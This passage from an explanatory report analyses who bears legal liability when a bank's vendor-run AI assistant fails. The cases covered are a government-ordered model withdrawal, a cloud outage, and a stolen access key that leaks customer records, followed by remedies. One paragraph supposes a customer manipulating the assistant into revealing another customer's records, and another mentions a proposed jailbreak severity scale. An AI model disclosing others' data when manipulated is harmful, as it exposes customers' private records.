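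At 23:20 the same day, an authority orders the AI provider to withdraw the model immediately. The platform switches it off before midnight, and the bank goes back to the form. This time engineers can't fix the problem, and nobody knows when the model will return. On Thursday at 08:00 the bank and the vendor decide to move the assistant to another model, which will take less time if they have already tested one.

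Whether anyone breached a duty in the outage depends on what each company promised. If the vendor ran the assistant from a single data centre, it has probably missed its availability target, and the bank should have noticed that weakness before signing. The platform may have kept its promise, since cloud companies often guarantee less to customers who run a service from one site than to those who spread it across several. The AI provider breaches no duty by obeying the order, but if the order came from the European Commission, the provider may have prompted it by breaking the AI Act earlier.

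The bank reports the outage to its financial supervisor, and the platform reports it to the national cybersecurity authority if it is significant under NIS2. The withdrawal is harder to classify as a security incident because it resulted from a lawful order, but reporting it is safer because EU law counts availability as part of security.

**Who can claim.** A six-hour outage is 360 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month:

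360 ÷ 43,200 = 0.83%, so the assistant was available 99.17% of the time

If the vendor promised 99.9% uptime and credits 10% of the monthly fee for missing it, the bank receives EUR 4,000. If extra staff and refunds cost EUR 25,000, the bank bears the remaining EUR 21,000.

The bank may receive no compensation for the withdrawal. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), most agreements with AI providers contain broad provisions that allow suspension for regulatory compliance. If the vendor's contract with the bank lacks a similar clause, the bank can claim against the vendor, which cannot recover the money from the AI provider. Claims from many customers might bankrupt a small vendor.

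The bank could try to challenge the order itself. In the EU courts, it would have to show that the order, though addressed to the AI provider, concerned the bank directly and individually, which customers can rarely do.

Both halves of this case closely resemble the outage at Google's London data centres on 20 October 2026, which disrupted Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and Revolut (ABC News, *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks*, 2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) traces the outage to an underground cable fault and wrongly configured control logic, and reports about six hours of problems at Google. Revolut's app and cards were still partly degraded at 17:00, some ten hours after the outage began (Neely, *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, 2026).

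The order resembles one that the US government gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The US order arrived at 17:21 in Washington (23:21 in Frankfurt) and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

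One American customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, did go to court, but it sued the government rather than Anthropic. Its Canadian developers had lost access, and it asked a federal judge to cancel the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions a week later.

The outage and the order require different backups. A second data centre would have kept the assistant running through the power fault but not the order. An older model from the same provider would have helped with the order in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed available, but not with the power fault if it ran in the same building. A second AI supplier can cover both if it uses a different cloud company. This condition matters because Microsoft's outage in November 2026, which Haranas says lasted over 24 hours,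 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Customer records leak through the vendor

The assistant looks up customers' details with a digital key that the bank issued to the vendor. An attacker steals the key. The model works properly throughout, and its weights are safe.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 22:00 | The attacker tricks a vendor engineer into revealing a password and finds the key |
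| Friday, 01:00–04:00 | The attacker uses the key to copy 40,000 customers' records from the bank's system |
| Friday, 08:30 | The vendor notices the theft and disables the key, which also stops the assistant |
| Friday, 12:00 | The vendor telephones the bank, whose DORA and GDPR clocks start |
| Friday, 13:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major |
| Friday, 17:00 | Its first DORA notification is due |
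| Monday, 12:00 | Its GDPR notification is due |
| Monday, 17:00 | Its intermediate DORA report is due, if it sent the first at 17:00 on Friday |

The vendor has probably breached its security duties under the GDPR and the contract. It called the bank after three and a half hours, which is within the 24 hours a good contract would allow but might still be too slow under the GDPR if the vendor knew at once whose records were involved.

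The bank is probably also at fault. Its key opened every customer's record, but the assistant needs only the record of the customer who is logged in. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggests giving each user the fewest permissions possible and, in more mature organisations, access that lasts only as long as a task. Either measure could have limited the theft to a few records. The bank's monitoring also failed. The attacker was opening more than 13,000 records an hour, and if the assistant normally opens 250, the bank's logs would have shown the increase.

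The bank reports to its financial supervisor and the data protection authority. It must also inform customers without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk or affects their financial interests. Nobody has to tell the AI Office, because the model did not cause the leak. The AI provider may have complied fully with Article 55.

Customers can claim compensation from the bank or the vendor. Under the GDPR, each company that shares responsibility for the damage is liable to the customer for all of it, and can then recover the other's share. Suppose 2,000 customers each receive EUR 300, and the bank spends EUR 400,000 on investigators, letters and a call centre:

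(2,000 × EUR 300) + EUR 400,000 = EUR 1 million

If the vendor is 70% responsible, its share is EUR 700,000. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, and the cap applies to its share of the compensation, it pays only EUR 480,000. The bank pays the other EUR 520,000, including EUR 220,000 of the vendor's share. The bank also bears any fine for its own failures and the profit it loses when customers leave.

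The outcome would change little if a customer had instead got the assistant to reveal someone else's records. The model would have contributed to the leak, but a leak at one bank is not a systemic risk, so the AI provider would probably still have met Article 55. A key that opened only the logged-in customer's record would have prevented this too.

A similar attack took place in August 2025. Attackers stole access tokens, a kind of digital key, from Drift, a customer-service and sales chatbot owned by the American company Salesloft. They used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, without exploiting any flaw in Salesforce's platform.

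### The gaps and the remedies on offer

In the first case, the bank learned of the theft from a newspaper. Arnold and Llerena propose making model theft reportable even when it causes no harm. This would inform governments, but not necessarily customers. The ESRB points to an existing framework that European financial authorities use to share information during a major cyber incident. The AI Office, which would receive the report about the stolen weights, is not a financial authority, so the framework would help the bank only if the AI Office passed on a warning and the AI Act's confidentiality rules allowed it to.

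Bove reports that Anthropic has proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is and a shared plan for responding. This could help the bank's vendor decide whether to add checks or take the assistant offline, but only if the companies shared their ratings with customers. The proposal would not cover stolen weights.

The sudden withdrawal in the second case has prompted more proposals. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company has an obvious interest in such a process, but its customers would benefit too if it included a notice period, which would give a bank time to switch models. The notice period would have to be waived for a model already causing serious harm, because a delay of even a few days could do more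 damage than the outage.

The ESRB calls for EU access to new frontier models, but it also warns against arrangements that admit only certain institutions or countries, because they would fragment the single market in finance. The EU cannot secure such access alone. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that after the June order, the EU had to negotiate with the White House instead of the developer, and that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off.

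A bank can follow Mishcon de Reya's advice without waiting for either government. The advice is to ask what would happen to the bank's important processes if a model became unavailable at 48 hours' notice or less, and to check what remedies its contracts provide.

For outages, the European Supervisory Authorities suggest that institutions plan for several systems failing at once and keep backups away from the risks that threaten the originals. Monzo, a British bank, has gone further and built a completely separate backup bank, according to Neely. A backup on that scale would be excessive for a customer-service assistant, but the card-blocking form applies the same idea on a small scale.

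The European Supervisory Authorities have also asked the critical providers they oversee how they manage the risks from frontier AI, and expect to cover those risks in their 2027 examinations. In the invented case, this oversight might cover the cloud platform, but not the vendor or the AI provider unless the authorities designate them too. Britain put four cloud companies, including Google Cloud, under direct financial oversight on 13 July 2026. Neely sees the October outage as a test of whether regulators will now ask how a failure in one zone reached so many banks.

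The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that institutions prevent leaks like the one in the third case by assessing, monitoring and enforcing security standards across the whole supply chain, including software makers and open-source communities. The bank could apply this advice to the vendor straight away by checking where it stores keys and what each key opens. It could not enforce a standard against the AI provider, which has no contractual duty to it. The vendor would first have to obtain better terms from the provider, and it is probably too small to insist on them.

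These remedies could give the bank earlier warnings, better backups and closer oversight of its suppliers, but it would still bear the fraud losses in the first case, the cost of changing models in the second and the losses above the vendor's cap in the third. Insurance or a higher cap could reduce these losses, but a cap helps only to the extent that the vendor can pay, so the bank should also ask to see the vendor's insurance policy.
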